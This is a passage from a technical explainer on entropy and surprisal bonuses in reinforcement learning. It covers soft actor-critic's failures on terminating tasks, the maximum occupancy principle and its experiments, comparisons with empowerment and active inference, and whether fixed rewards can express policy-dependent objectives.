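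Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a bonus that treats duplicate actions as one. If each action has only one possible outcome, the bonus is the surprisal of the total probability of all actions that lead to the same next state. In the example, pressing either waiting button then earns the surprisal of the total probability of waiting, and the probability of searching returns to 0.731. The bonus is still policy-dependent, but it now depends on the probabilities of outcomes rather than of individual actions. They report that it worked in a grid of four rooms where the goal lay to the left and the agent had many duplicate actions for moving right.

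Merging doesn't help when the extra actions are useless in different ways. If one action earns 1 and 99 distinct actions earn 0, the best policy at α = 1 takes the good action less than 3 per cent of the time. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) calls this the main drawback of softmax policies: poor actions together take up a lot of probability, even if each is unlikely.

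Mohammadpour and colleagues instead divide the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there, so that the largest possible bonus is the same wherever the agent has a choice. In their two-route example, the probability of the direct route becomes 1/3 for any n of 2 or more. The agent still favours the route with a further choice, but adding options to that choice no longer strengthens the preference.

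### Absolute and relative entropy

A designer can also measure the policy's randomness relative to a reference policy π₀, by replacing −α ln π(a|s) with −α ln(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)). The average of this term is −α times the KL divergence from π₀, a penalty that is also common in training language models. As *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) derives, the best policy is then proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α), and the value of a state is

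V(s) = α ln Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α).

The penalty replaces the plain sum with a weighted average. If π₀ is uniform over n actions, the penalty reduces the value of each decision by α ln n compared with the entropy bonus. When every state has the same number of actions, this reduction is the same everywhere, so it doesn't change the best policy in an endless task. When the number of actions differs between states, the reduction removes the preference for states with many actions. The room with four equivalent actions is now worth 1.386 − 1.386 = 0 a step, the same as a room with one action and no reward, so any positive reward in the one-action room makes it more valuable.

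The table shows a single decision in which one action earns 1 and the rest earn 0, with α = 1.

| Number of actions | Probability of the good action | Value with entropy bonus | Value with KL penalty from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.731 | 1.313 | 0.620 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 1.744 | 0.357 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 4.622 | 0.017 |

The entropy bonus and the KL penalty give the same policy within the decision. But useless actions raise the decision's value under the entropy bonus and lower it under the KL penalty, so the two objectives can lead an agent to make opposite choices at an earlier state. Mohammadpour and colleagues point out that the KL penalty still has a range of ln n, where n is the number of actions. For a policy that always takes one action, the penalty is ln 4 in a state with four actions and ln 100 in a state with a hundred.

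The KL penalty does not solve the problem of duplicate buttons either. A uniform reference policy over one search button and two wait buttons gives waiting a weight of 2/3, and the robot still searches with probability 0.576. A reference policy of 1/2 for searching and 1/4 for each wait button restores the probability of searching to 0.731. The designer still has to decide which actions count as different, and does so by choosing π₀.

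### Where the idea came from

According to Bolland and colleagues, Williams and Peng added the policy's entropy to the reward in 1991, and the name "maximum entropy" came later, with work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 and Toussaint in 2009. The 2008 paper was about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, credit Ziebart's 2010 thesis with the formulation in which the agent maximises task reward and entropy together over the whole future.

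A related line of work began with control theory and the relative version. In Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), the controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly and pays for departing from what the system would do if left alone. Todorov's lecture slides, *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2014), write the cost of a step from state x as q(x) + KL(u‖p), where q(x) is the cost of being in x, u is the controlled distribution over next states and p is the uncontrolled one. If v(x) is the smallest expected total cost from x, in a task without discounting, then z(x) = exp(−v(x)) satisfies

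z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′).

This equation is linear in z, so we can solve it with linear algebra. The soft Bellman equation has the same exponential form, but discounting and chance outcomes generally make it nonlinear.

Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018, applied the idea to robots and other systems with continuous actions. One neural network, the actor, represents the policy, and another, the critic, estimates Q, including future bonuses. The algorithm learns from a store of past transitions. It can adjust α during training, lowering it when the policy's entropy is above a target and raising it when the entropy is below.

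### Tasks that can end

Yu and colleagues tested soft actor-critic on a deliberately simple task, SimpleChain. It has five nodes in a row, and the agent starts at the leftmost. The agent receives a reward of −0.05 for each step until it reaches the rightmost node, which ends the episode. The agent does best by moving right four times. An action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers of at least 0.8 move the agent right.

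For continuous actions, the bonus uses probability density instead of probability. A uniform policy over this range has a density of 1/2 and an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. With α = 0.2, the bonus is about 0.14 a step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 for each step before it finishes and nothing afterward. Even an agent that never moves right, and picks uniformly among the leftward actions, nets 0.2 × ln 1.8 − 0.05, or about 0.07 a step. The best policy under the combined reward avoids finishing, so the problem doesn't come from poor learning.

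In nine training runs with α held at 0.2, soft actor-critic made almost no progress towards reaching the last node within the 50-step limit. When the algorithm could adjust α, it eventually succeeded every time, but it needed more experience than SACLite and SACZero, two variants that Yu and colleagues designed. SACLite leaves the bonus out of the critic's estimates and uses entropy only when updating the policy in the current state. SACZero subtracts a running average from the bonus, so an average step earns no bonus.

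The problem disappeared when Yu and colleagues made the task endless, so that the agent could keep collecting bonuses at the rightmost node. All three algorithms then learned to go to that node and stay there. An equal bonus at every step changes the best policy only in a task that can end, because the agent can then collect more bonuses by prolonging the episode.

Whether the bonus favors longer or shorter episodes can depend on the units of the actions. If an engineer rescales the controls to run from −0.1 to 0.1, a uniform policy has a density of 5 and an entropy of −1.61. The bonus then becomes a penalty at every step, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode early, even in a task where it should keep going.

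A simulated two-legged robot had the same problem as the SimpleChain agent. It earned reward for moving forward and lost 100 points if it fell, which also ended the episode. Partway through training with soft actor-critic, it learned to do the splits and stay there, collecting entropy bonuses until time ran out. Robots trained with SACLite and SACZero quickly stopped doing this.

The entropy reward sometimes hurt performance on endless tasks too. Soft actor-critic did much worse than SACLite on two of four endless robot-arm tasks, although the algorithms scored about the same on four standard locomotion tasks. Yu and colleagues conclude that most of the practical benefit of entropy comes from using it in the policy update, and little from including it in future rewards.

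### Tasks that need precision

The bonus can also steer an agent away from states where it must act precisely. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent makes two decisions, each a number from −1 to 1. The agent enters a good state if the first number is negative and a bad state otherwise. In the good state, it earns 1 if its second number is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it earns −1 whatever number it chooses. The discount factor is 0.99 and α is 1.

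Without the bonus, the good state is clearly better. With it, an agent in the good state must put almost all its probability into a tenth of the range, where the density is 5 and the bonus is −1.61, for a total of about −0.61. In the bad state it can choose freely and get a bonus of 0.69, for a total of −0.31. After discounting, the two branches are worth −0.603 and −0.304, so the softmax policy picks the bad one 57 per cent of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse. Its policy was a single bell-shaped curve that settled in the middle of the bad half, and nearly every run ended with −1.

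Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with continuous actions, one can add states to any decision process so that the best policy for the task stays the same, but the best policy with the bonus does as badly on the task as the worst policy in the original process. More training can't fix this, because the bonus has changed the objective the algorithm optimizes.

In their experiments, soft actor-critic scored lower than PPO, a popular algorithm that they ran without an entropy bonus, at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor with realistic dynamics and controlling a four-legged robot. It scored higher than PPO on three other tasks, including one where the agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. Moving straight towards the goal earned immediate reward, and PPO got stuck in front of the wall, while soft actor-critic found the way round. So a policy that is slightly wrong for the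 task can be easier to learn than the right one, and still earn more reward than the policy an algorithm finds without the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a second critic without the bonus and used its estimates wherever they differed greatly from the first critic's. This improved soft actor-critic's performance on the vehicle and the quadrotor. They don't propose this method as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics properly requires checking the whole range of actions in each state, which is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

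## What agents do when surprisal is their only reward

In the examples so far, the surprisal bonus competed with a task. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues drop the task and study agents that maximise only the bonus. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the goal of behaviour is to occupy as much as possible of the space of future actions and states, and food or money matters only because it lets an agent keep moving. They offer the principle as both a theory of animal behaviour and a way to build artificial agents.

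The return of a path s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on is

−Σₜ γᵗ ln( π(aₜ|sₜ)^α P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)^β ).

This is the discounted sum of the two-part reward described earlier, which is higher for improbable actions and outcomes. With β = 0, it is the surprisal bonus with every task reward set to zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note in the published version of the paper that the only free weight is the ratio β/α, because multiplying both weights by the same number only rescales the return.

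A path counts as unoccupied here if it is improbable, even if the agent has taken it many times. An agent that forever tosses a fair coin to choose between two squares earns ln 2 at each toss, although it never goes anywhere new. In open space without obstacles or dangers, the best policy is a random walk. More interesting behaviour has to come from the limits that the environment puts on the agent.

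### Why the logarithm

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' proof that only surprisal adds up along a path rests on four conditions on C, the gain from making a transition.

- The gain depends only on the transition's probability p, which is the probability of the action times the probability of the next state.
- Less probable transitions bring a larger gain.
- C has a continuous derivative.
- Gains add up: the average gain from two-step paths equals the average gain from the first step plus the average gain from the second.

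The last condition rules out many functions that satisfy the other three. For example, C(p) = 1 − p meets the first three conditions but fails the last. A path of two fair coin tosses has probability 1/4 and so a gain of 3/4, while the separate tosses have gains of 1/2 each, which add up to 1.

The proof first shows that C(1) = 0. Two steps that each have probability 1 also have probability 1 together, so C(1) = C(1) + C(1). If a step of probability t then leads to n equally likely successors, additivity requires C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n) for every t and n. Differentiating this equation with respect to t and using the continuity of the derivative shows that t times C′(t) is constant, so C(p) = −k ln p for some positive k.

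However, the theorem supports the formula only when α and β are equal, because its conditions apply to the joint probability of action and next state, which gives the two surprisals equal weight. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then let α and β differ, and set β = 0 in their experiments unless they say otherwise. The value of β makes no difference in a deterministic environment, where the next state has no surprisal. In a random environment, an agent with β = 0 maximises a different quantity from the one the theorem singles out.

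### Four rooms

The main experiment takes place on a grid of four rooms, each five squares by five, with narrow openings between neighbouring rooms. Each room has a food source in the corner furthest from its openings. An agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares or stay put, but it can't choose to walk into a wall. It uses one unit of energy per step and can store up to 100. When its energy reaches zero, it dies, and from then on its only action is to stay put. The state consists of the agent's position and its energy.

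Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared three agents in this world. The occupancy agent had α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99. The random walker chose uniformly among the available actions. The third agent maximised reward, described in the main text as food but defined in the supplement as 1 for every step alive, plus a bonus for eating that was 100,000 times smaller. To give this survival agent some variety, they made it act at random with probability 0.45 and take its best action otherwise. They chose 0.45 because the agent then lived as long as the occupancy agent. They computed the occupancy and survival policies exactly from the rules of the world, so differences in learning did not affect the comparison.

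In episodes of 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent went through all four rooms and visited every square, except when food supplied little energy. The survival agent spent most of its time around one food source and on average didn't cover the whole grid. The random walker died before exploring much of the grid. When the occupancy agent's energy was low, though, it headed for food with little or no variation.

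The comparison favours the occupancy agent in two ways. The survival agent was equally likely to take a random step at every energy level, even when starving, which gave it good reason to stay near food. Its tiny bonus for eating also broke ties in favour of the food source. An agent rewarded only for survival would have no preference between staying there and touring the rooms if both were equally safe. The experiment does show that an agent with no reward for eating or staying alive did both, and varied its behaviour only when it had enough energy to do so safely.

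### Why the agent eats

A dead agent has one action and one possible next state, so it earns no reward from then on. A living agent usually has several actions and earns up to ln 9 (about 2.20) per step. The soft Bellman equation passes this difference back to earlier decisions.

Suppose the agent has five units of energy and is four moves from food, with only one route short enough. Suppose also, for simplicity, that eating would let it choose freely among nine actions forever. That future is worth 2.20/(1 − 0.99), or about 220, which falls to about 211 when discounted over four moves. A wrong move leaves four units of energy, which are worth at most 4 × 2.20 = 8.8 in surprisal before the agent dies. The difference is more than 200, so the softmax favours the right move by odds of at least e²⁰⁰ to 1. The policy still gives every action some probability, but in practice the agent would never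 make the wrong move.

When the agent is well fed, most moves lead to futures of nearly equal value, so their probabilities are nearly equal too. The same formula produces wandering at high energy and movement that looks purposeful at low energy. A penalty for diverging from a uniform policy would not have this effect. It removes the preference for states with more actions, so an agent trained on it alone moves at random.

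### Noise, cats, pets and robots

When β is above zero, the agent also earns a reward for unpredictable outcomes. To test this, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that every action moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. In the middle of that room, an agent with β = 0.3 earns an extra 0.3 × ln 9, or 0.66, per step. Agents with a larger β spent more time in the noisy room. But an agent can't steer towards food there, and agents with a higher discount factor, which give more weight to the future, spent less time in it.

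The other experiments had the same pattern of variety within limits:

- **A mouse and a cat.** The mouse must leave a safe area to eat while a cat chases it. The occupancy agent often lured the cat round an obstacle and then ran to the food, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. An agent rewarded for survival went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time.
- **A pole on a cart.** The run ends if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. The survival agent kept the pole nearly upright. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side in what the paper calls dancing.
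- **A pet behind a fence.** The agent can open or close a fence that confines a randomly moving pet. With β = 0 the fence was open about half the time, and with β = 1 almost always.
- **A four-legged robot.** Soft actor-critic, with all task rewards set to zero, learned to keep the robot on its feet and walk around, with occasional jumps and spins. When the robot also needed food, it went straight to the source and wandered afterwards.

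Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe the agent with the pet as showing a basic form of altruism. The agent gives up some of its own variety of action by no longer using the lever. But the same term rewards it for the pet's freedom and for noise in the noisy room. The pet's position is part of the state, and a pet with more room makes the next state less predictable, so a box of bouncing balls behind the fence would bring the same reward.

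### What the designer still chooses

The principle is appealing partly because nobody has to write a reward function. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that reward functions are often arbitrary. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner could maximise the weight or volume of the dust it collects, or its energy efficiency. Their formula avoids having to choose between these, but its results depend on several other choices.

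The occupancy agent's behaviour depends partly on which actions are available. In the corner of a room, where the food is, the agent has only four actions because walls block the rest. Its largest possible bonus there is ln 4, or 1.39, compared with ln 9, or 2.20, in the middle of the room. Lingering over food therefore reduces the occupancy agent's reward but not the survival agent's. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave living agents nine actions on every square, the occupancy agent's behaviour changed.

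The treatment of death matters even more. The agent avoids death because the designer has given a dead agent only one action. If the simulation instead accepted all nine commands from a dead agent and ignored them, choosing among them at random would earn 2.20 per step forever, which is as much as any living agent can get from its actions. The surprisal bonus doesn't depend on whether actions have any effect, as the robot with duplicate waiting buttons showed.

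With continuous controls, changing the units can turn the bonus into a penalty, as in the earlier example. If death is worth zero, the agent then does better by dying immediately.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, makes a related objection from physics. When an organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and the entropy of the whole system rises. An agent that only maximised entropy should therefore seek death. The agents in these experiments don't, because the model separates actions from states in advance and assigns death zero entropy. On Kiefer's account, this separation is a hidden constraint that functions as a survival instinct.

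An animal's body, not a designer, determines which movements it can make and when it can make none. But someone building an artificial agent has to write down the actions and terminal states, and can use them to control behaviour much as they would use a reward. For example, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that shrinking the occupancy agent's energy store made it eat much more often, just as lowering the temperature did for an agent with an explicit reward for food.

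### Empowerment and the free energy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare their principle with two other theories that use no task reward. One is empowerment, and the version they use takes the maximum over all action probabilities. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent could reach in a given number of moves. An agent can therefore have high empowerment while always doing the same thing. In the four rooms, an agent that moved to the neighbouring state with the highest five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, the agent kept the pole near upright, because small pushes from there lead to the most varied outcomes.

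The free energy principle, from neuroscience, holds that organisms act to remain in the states they expect to be in. Active inference is the theory of action built on it. In the version that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues test, the agent minimises the KL divergence between the states it predicts and a distribution of preferred states. They prove that there is always an optimal deterministic policy. At the last step, the objective is linear in the action probabilities, so some single action is at least as good as any mixture, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. They also show that, in a deterministic world where the agent prefers all living states equally, the discounted version amounts to a fixed reward for staying alive.

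Kiefer disputes how much this comparison proves, because active inference is a theory about agents that must infer hidden facts, and the agents in these experiments could see everything. In fuller versions of the theory, agents also maximise the entropy of their choice of policy, which would restore some randomness. And a negative β turns the occupancy formula into an approximation of empowerment, because the agent then seeks varied actions with predictable results. Kiefer concludes that agents in all three theories maximise entropy under constraints, and that the theories differ mainly in whether those constraints are explicit.

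Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, answer the point about hidden facts. Moreno-Bote also co-wrote the original paper. Their world is a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. In one version, a full source has a 20 per cent chance of emptying at each step, and an empty one has a 20 per cent chance of refilling. The agent can check a source only by standing on it. Between visits, it relies on a belief about how likely the source is to be full. If the source was full when the agent left, that probability is 0.8 after one step and 0.68 after two. The reward becomes −ln π(a|s,b), where b is the belief, and the soft Bellman equation works as before with the belief as part of the state.

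The occupancy agent again wandered when it had plenty of energy and headed for food when it had little. The active inference agent mostly stayed near one source, where it could both eat and resolve its uncertainty. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also ran the active inference agent with several levels of randomness in its choice of actions. At the level where the two agents had similar policy entropy and lifespans, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. None of these levels made the active inference agent travel as often as the occupancy agent.

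This is better evidence than the four-room comparison, because the active inference agent also became less random as its energy fell. But the test used one small grid where the agent could only be uncertain about the two food sources, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference to explore more widely where uncertainty is more widespread. They also say that maximum occupancy has no parameter to tune. This is true of the weights once β is zero, but the discount factor and the rule that a starved agent can only stay put remain.

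### Does variety produce knowledge?

Viteri and colleagues test whether an agent that goes everywhere necessarily learns a lot. For a range of intrinsic rewards, they assume that the agent finds the best policy for its reward and ask how informative that policy's experience is.

Their criterion compares two policies, A and B, that face the same set of possible worlds. Someone who sees only the history that A collected, and doesn't know which world is the actual one, has to imitate the history that B would have collected from the start. They may use random numbers. The error is the total variation distance between the distributions of the imitated and real histories, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, measured in the world where this distance is greatest. A explores at least as well as B if, for every length of B's history, the error can be made as small as one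 likes by running A for longer. If B does not also explore at least as well as A, then A strictly dominates B.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns the display off. Play mode keeps the display on, and the agent presses buttons to set a digit on it while a coin toss sets the colour. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

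Inspection is strictly better than play by the criterion. Anyone with the inspecting agent's history can imitate the display, because its rules are known. But no one can recover the startup answer from the history of an agent that chose play, because the alarm could still ring after any finite silence. If a policy inspects with probability s, the smallest possible error in reproducing that answer is (1−s)/2, however long the agent waits.

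Several familiar rewards nevertheless favour play. A count bonus favours it over any run of at least 64 steps because the active display keeps producing a wider range of observations. A discounted reward for surprising observations favours it because the coin tosses never become predictable, and empowerment favours it because the buttons control the digit. As Viteri and colleagues define them, none of these three rewards depends on the policy's probabilities, so an agent can prefer uninformative variety even when its reward is not policy-dependent. A discounted reward for information gained about the world leads the agent to inspect instead.

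A separate example for maximum occupancy has five states and one unknown bit. From the start state, the agent can choose READ or NOISE. READ leads to one of two states, depending on the bit. NOISE leads to one of two other states, chosen by a fair coin toss. All four destinations are absorbing, so only the agent's first action earns any reward. The weights are α = β = 1.

In any given world the bit is fixed, so READ has only one possible outcome and its next-state entropy is 0, while that of NOISE is ln 2. The softmax therefore gives READ a weight of e⁰ = 1 and NOISE a weight of e^(ln 2) = 2, so every optimal policy reads the bit with probability 1/3.

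| Probability of READ | Action entropy | Average next-state entropy | Total | Error in reproducing READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 1.040 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 | 0.637 | 0.462 | 1.099 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1/2 |

The most informative policy has the lowest total in the table, and the reward for noise is only part of the reason. Setting β = 0 removes that reward, but the agent still reads the bit only half the time, because a surprisal bonus on actions always favours mixing two otherwise equal choices. The agent also reads with probability 1/2 if next-state entropy is defined by its beliefs, as in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's general formula, and it starts out thinking both values of the bit are equally likely, because READ and NOISE then look equally unpredictable to it.

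The example is deliberately simple, in that knowing the bit doesn't help the agent later. If an agent with beliefs needed the bit to find food and would otherwise starve, it would read the bit almost every time, for the same reason that a hungry agent in the four rooms walks straight to the corner. An occupancy agent seeks both knowledge and food only to the extent that they keep later choices open.

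## Whether a fixed reward can express the same objective

With a surprisal bonus at temperature 1, the robot that earns 1 for searching and 0 for waiting does best by searching with probability 0.731. To avoid policy-dependent rewards, a designer might try to get the same result from a fixed reward. A fixed reward can make this policy one of the best, but can't make it better than every alternative or rank all the robot's policies in the same order as the surprisal bonus does.

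### A straight line and a curve

Suppose a fixed reward gives x for searching and y for waiting. A robot that searches with probability p then has an expected return of px + (1−p)y, which is linear in p. Searching with probability 0.731 is therefore best only if x and y are equal, in which case every other policy is just as good.

With the surprisal bonus, the total is no longer linear in p. It becomes p + αH(p), where H(p) is the policy's entropy. The second derivative is −α/(p(1−p)), which is never above −4α, so the total curves downwards everywhere and has at most one maximum. The maximum can't be at either end, because the slope of the entropy is infinite there, and giving a small enough probability to an action the policy never takes raises the total. The best policy is therefore unique and mixed.

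The same contrast holds with many states, where return under a fixed reward is linear in occupancy. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some decision processes and some curved objectives, no reward function R(s,a) has the same set of best policies as the objective. An entropy objective may have no deterministic best policy, though every fixed reward has one.

The argument depends on the best policy being mixed, but some policy-dependent rewards have deterministic best policies. Suppose the bonus for an action of probability p is α(1−p) instead of −α ln p. If p is the probability that the robot searches, its expected total is p + 2αp(1−p). At α = 1 this peaks at p = 0.75, but at α = 0.4 it is still rising at p = 1, so the robot should always search. A plain reward of 1 for searching has the same best policy. With the surprisal bonus, the best policy is never deterministic when more than one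 action is available, because the slope of the expected bonus is infinite at p = 0 and p = 1.

### Freezing the bonus

The best candidate for an equivalent fixed reward is the task reward plus the bonus, calculated for each action under one chosen policy and then held constant. If that policy searches with probability 0.731, the fixed reward is 1.313 for both actions. At 0.5 it is 1.693 for searching and 0.693 for waiting, and at 0.9 it is 1.105 for searching and 2.303 for waiting.

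| Policy | Total with the real bonus | Frozen at 0.5 | Frozen at 0.731 | Frozen at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 1 | 1.693 | 1.313 | 1.105 |
| Search with probability 0.9 | 1.225 | 1.593 | 1.313 | 1.225 |
| Search with probability 0.731 | 1.313 | 1.424 | 1.313 | 1.427 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1.193 | 1.193 | 1.313 | 1.704 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 2.303 |

Each frozen reward gives the right total for the policy it came from. The reward frozen at 0.5 rightly favours more searching and the one frozen at 0.9 rightly favours less, but they overshoot to "always search" and "always wait" respectively. The reward frozen at 0.731 gives every policy the same total, so a robot trained on it has no reason to move towards 0.731 or away from it. Adding a rule for breaking ties doesn't help unless 0.731 is already built into the rule. For example, "choose the most random of the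 tied policies" leads to searching and waiting with equal probability.

The same tie appears in problems with many states. The simplified robot that earns 3 for searching and 1 for waiting, and must recharge after each search, does best at α = 1 by searching with probability 0.708. Freezing the bonuses at that policy gives fixed rewards of 3.345 for searching and 2.230 for waiting. "Always search" then returns 1.333 × 3.345 = 4.46, and "always wait" returns 2 × 2.230 = 4.46. The best policy has the same return with the policy-dependent bonus. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, call this the indifference condition and use it to check whether a trained policy is optimal. A policy isn't optimal if the actions it takes in some state have different total returns under its frozen rewards.

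This tie depends on the bonus being logarithmic. With the bonus 1−p and α = 1, the best policy searches with probability 0.75, and freezing the bonus there gives a reward of 1.25 for searching and 0.75 for waiting. "Always search" is then strictly best, so the original policy is no longer optimal. A frozen bonus doesn't shrink as an action becomes more likely. With surprisal, this is harmless because it changes every action's reward by the same amount. With other bonuses, the designer has to freeze the derivative of the total objective with respect to each action's probability, which is 0.5 for both actions when the policy searches with probability 0.75.

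### Ranking every policy

Subramani and colleagues compare ways of specifying objectives by the rankings of policies that each can produce. One way can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They compare 17 ways and determine, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express the second. They use whole rankings because training often stops short of the best policy, and a ranking can still be used to compare two imperfect policies. By this standard, the reward frozen at 0.731 is useless because it ranks all policies equally.

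Their general form for rewards like the surprisal bonus is regularised reinforcement learning, which scores a policy by

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) − α F(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

Here F is any function that assigns a number to a probability distribution over actions. Setting α to zero removes the extra term, so regularised reinforcement learning can express every ranking that an ordinary reward function can.

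A fixed reward cannot express every policy-dependent objective. In Subramani and colleagues' counterexample, an agent chooses once between two paths with equal returns, and its objective is the expected return minus α times the entropy of its choice. Choosing randomly between the paths therefore ranks below always taking either one when α is positive, and above both when α is negative. No function that assigns a number to each path can produce either ranking, because the expected value of a random choice always lies between the values of the two paths.

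This rules out more than ordinary reward functions, because a number assigned to each complete path can also represent count bonuses, rewards that depend on a finite memory, and long-run average reward. Adding history to the state makes many rewards fixed, but it can't reproduce the surprisal bonus in this example, where the agent makes a single choice and has no earlier history.

Regularised reinforcement learning also can't express some objectives. For example, suppose there are two states, every action leads to the other state, and the starting state is random. The designer wants the agent to take different actions in the two states and doesn't mind which action goes with which state. Regularised reinforcement learning can't express this because it scores each state separately. If action B scores higher than action A in the second state for an agent that takes A in the first, then B also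 scores higher for an agent that takes B in the first. A fixed reward with memory can express the objective by giving a reward of 1 whenever an action differs from the previous one. Another kind of policy-dependent reward, the surprisal of an action's overall frequency across both states, can also express it. An agent that uses each action half the time then averages ln 2 per step, and an agent that always uses the same one gets 0.

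Subramani and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state. Their impossibility results also hold when policies can use memory, because a ranking of the larger set of policies contains a ranking of the smaller one. The paper doesn't assess how hard each kind of objective is to optimise.

### The independence axiom

Economists ran into the same problem in the theory of choice under risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person's preferences between lotteries match the expected value of some utility function exactly when they satisfy a few axioms. The person must rank all lotteries consistently. The ranking must be continuous, so that mixing a very small chance of something else into a lottery doesn't reverse a strict preference. The preferences must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion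 doesn't change which of the two the person prefers.

The robot with the surprisal bonus violates independence. Its total is 1.193 for tossing a fair coin, 1 for "always search" and 0 for "always wait". Tossing the coin is a half-and-half mixture of searching and waiting, and "always search" is a half-and-half mixture of searching and searching. The two mixtures differ only in their second halves, so under independence the coin toss could rank above "always search" only if waiting ranked above searching. The coin toss ranks higher even though waiting ranks below searching.

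Etchart (2002) explains that expected utility is affine in the probabilities, so the utility of a mixture of lotteries is the same mixture of their utilities. Preferences that violate independence therefore have no expected-utility form, even if they satisfy the other axioms. Subramani and colleagues conclude that, in an environment with finitely many possible paths, if no reward defined as a function of the path can express a ranking of lotteries over paths, the ranking violates continuity or independence. They add that someone who accepts both axioms might wonder what they would gain from more expressive objectives.

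Breaking independence is not obviously a mistake. Peter Diamond gave a well-known example in 1967, which Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* presents with one kidney and two patients. A patient's utility is 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, and social welfare is the sum of the two expected utilities. Giving the kidney to either patient yields a welfare of 1. Tossing a coin yields 1/2 + 1/2, which is also 1, so the toss adds nothing. Diamond found this strange and used it against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which assumes that social preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson describe the intuition that an impartial planner would rather hold a lottery than simply pick one of two people with an equal claim to something indivisible. Multiplying the two expected utilities instead of adding them would give the lottery a higher welfare. If the first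 patient gets the kidney with probability p, the product is p(1−p), which is concave, like entropy, and peaks at a fair toss.

Such preferences can seem unstable over time. Suppose the coin has come up for the first patient. The doctor's preference for a toss over giving the kidney to one patient for certain now favours tossing again, and would do so after every toss. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports the charge that people with preferences of this kind are dynamically inconsistent and can end up betting against themselves. It also reports Mark Machina's reply, from his article a year earlier, *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. Machina replies that the charge treats a risk as irrelevant once it has passed, which is a version of the separability that these people reject. On his view, the doctor can consistently refuse a second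 toss because the second patient has already had a fair chance.

An agent with the surprisal bonus avoids the problem in a different way. If the robot's weighted coin comes up "wait", the robot gains nothing by switching, because both actions have the same total. It would want to toss again only if a second toss brought a second bonus, and the designer gives the bonus once per action. The soft Bellman equation also gives the same plan from every later state as it gave at the start, so the plan stays consistent over time even though independence fails within a single choice.

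### Curved objectives over states

Other policy-dependent rewards are nonlinear in how often the agent visits each state. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) suggest that a natural aim for an agent with no task is to spread its visits over the states as evenly as possible. They measure evenness by the entropy of d(s), the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state s. The derivative of the entropy with respect to d(s) is −ln d(s) − 1, which is the surprisal of the state minus 1.

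Suppose a doorway leads to two rooms, and the agent must stay forever in whichever it enters. Ignoring the time in the doorway, a policy that goes left with probability 0.9 makes the left room worth 0.105 per step and the right room 2.303. Freezing the reward at those values would send every agent to the right. The best policy tosses a fair coin, which makes each room worth 0.693, and the frozen reward is again a tie. (No single run visits both rooms under any policy. The even spread exists only across runs.)

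In some environments a fixed reward can express this objective completely. The simplified can-collecting robot spends a third of its discounted time with a low battery if it always searches, and less if it sometimes waits. Since a third is below half, more searching always makes the split between high and low battery more even. A fixed reward of 1 for each step with a low battery therefore ranks the robot's policies in the same order as state entropy does. The impossibility result is only that no such reward exists in some environments, including the two rooms.

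Zahavy and colleagues call a problem a convex MDP when its objective is a curved function of occupancy in this sense. Besides exploration, examples include imitating an expert by matching the expert's occupancy, and learning a set of skills that lead to different states. The surprisal bonus is also an example, because if f(d) is the discounted sum of the policy's entropies, the slope of f with respect to d(s,a) is exactly −ln π(a|s).

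Hazan and colleagues deal with the changing reward by holding it constant for one round at a time. Their algorithm

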